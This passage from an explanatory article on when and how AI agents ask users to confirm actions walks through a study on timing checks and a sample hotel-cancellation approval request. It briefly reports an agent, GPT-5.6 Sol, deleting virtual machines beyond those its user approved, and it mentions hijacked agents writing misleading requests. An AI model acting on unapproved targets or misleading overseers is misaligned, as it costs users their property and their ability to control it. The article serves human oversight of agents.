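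No people judged the reports, so it is unclear how much they would help a human reviewer. With a weaker reviewer model, observed effects cut false alarms from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. A hurried person might also be reassured by a tidy report without understanding it.

Caper can't reverse effects outside its isolated environment, so it can't try a hotel cancellation and then undo it. But many booking sites show the refund before the final click. An agent can stop at that page, read the terms and ask the user whether to continue. This provides much of the information a trial cancellation would, without the risk.

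### A plan, an action or a finished batch

Even a well-written request can come too early or too late. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models the timing as a trade-off. Each check takes the user's time, but if an early mistake goes unnoticed, the user later has to find it, explain the correction and wait while the agent repeats the work.

Suppose the user has checked everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task correctly is

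T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × B(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [D + F + R + B(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over the steps from *i* + 1 to *j*. C is the time needed to check the work, D to find the error, F to explain the correction and R to redo the work. B(k) is the shortest expected time to finish from step *k*. The program works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check, and chooses the *j* that gives the smallest total.

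Whether to check an agent's work along the way or only at the end depends largely on how reliable the agent is. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, all ten steps of a task succeed only about 35% of the time, so checks along the way are worthwhile. At 99% per step, all ten succeed about 90% of the time, and it often makes sense to check only at the end.

The researchers tested the schedule with 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Participants took an average of 229 seconds per task with checks along the way, compared with 265 seconds when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. The schedule reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early, but increased it slightly when the mistake came late.

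The simulated agent got between 87.5% and 93% of its steps right, so the results apply better to the error-prone agents of 2025 than to current ones. The model also accounts only for time, so as agents became more reliable, it would call for fewer confirmations of every action, including irreversible payments. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could add mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

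Each time to ask lets the user catch different mistakes.

| When the user answers | What they can catch in the hotel task | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work, on a plan | The agent intends to cancel the old room before it has a new one | A fee the agent hasn't discovered yet |
| Just before one action | The agent has selected the wrong reservation | A better hotel that it passed over earlier |
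| After a batch of work | The message to the colleagues gives the wrong dates, if it is still a draft | Anything the agent has already sent or paid for |

Zhou and colleagues recommend having users approve plans because early mistakes often come from a poorly explained goal, but they didn't test this approach. Claude Code users do reject far more plans than single actions. Still, a user who approves a plan to cancel the old hotel hasn't agreed to lose a deposit that nobody knew about. The agent needs to ask separately about the cancellation once it has read the terms.

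### Two requests to cancel the old hotel

A poor request for the cancellation might look like this:

> **Allow the agent to click "Continue" on this website?**
>
> Allow once | Always allow on this site | Deny

With invented names and prices, a good one might look like this:

> **Cancel your room at the Hotel Alfama, 12–15 March?**
>
> You asked the agent to find a cheaper hotel and "cancel the old one".
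>
> This is booking 4471, for one room. You paid €480. The hotel will refund €420 and keep €60. *(See the hotel's cancellation page)*
>
> Your new room costs €390, so you will save €30 in total. You can cancel the new room free of charge until 10 March. *(See the new booking)*
>
> After midnight tonight, Lisbon time, the Hotel Alfama will refund nothing. If you don't answer, the agent will keep both bookings.
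>
> Cancel this booking | Keep this booking

A good request **names the action and its target**. Users can't tell from "Continue" that the next click cancels a hotel room, but they can spot a wrong reservation if the request lists the hotel, dates and booking number. If the user approves cancelling booking 4471, the harness should apply that approval only to that booking and ask again if the agent tries to cancel another. This check is needed because an agent may act on the wrong target, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it deleted virtual machines other than the ones its user had approved.

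The request repeats the user's own words, so someone returning to the task hours later can compare the action with what they asked for. It also adds up the consequences. The new room is €90 cheaper, but the lost deposit reduces the saving to €30, which the user may decide isn't worth the trouble. If the request showed only the cancellation fee, the user would have to work out the saving themselves.

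The links let the user check the facts at their source. If the agent couldn't find the refund terms, it should say so in the request instead of leaving out the line. The request includes a deadline and what happens if the user doesn't answer, because the user may be asleep or busy. Keeping both bookings is the better default here only because the user can still cancel the new room for free.

The button labels describe what will happen, and each choice applies only to this booking. An "Always allow on this site" button would save a click, but it could let the agent cancel a future booking without asking.

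The harness should fill in the facts from the booking pages, because a hijacked or mistaken agent could write a request that looks just as clear but is wrong. Someone still has to make sure the harness reads the right page. If it took the refund amount from a page an attacker controlled, the careful layout would make the false figure more convincing.
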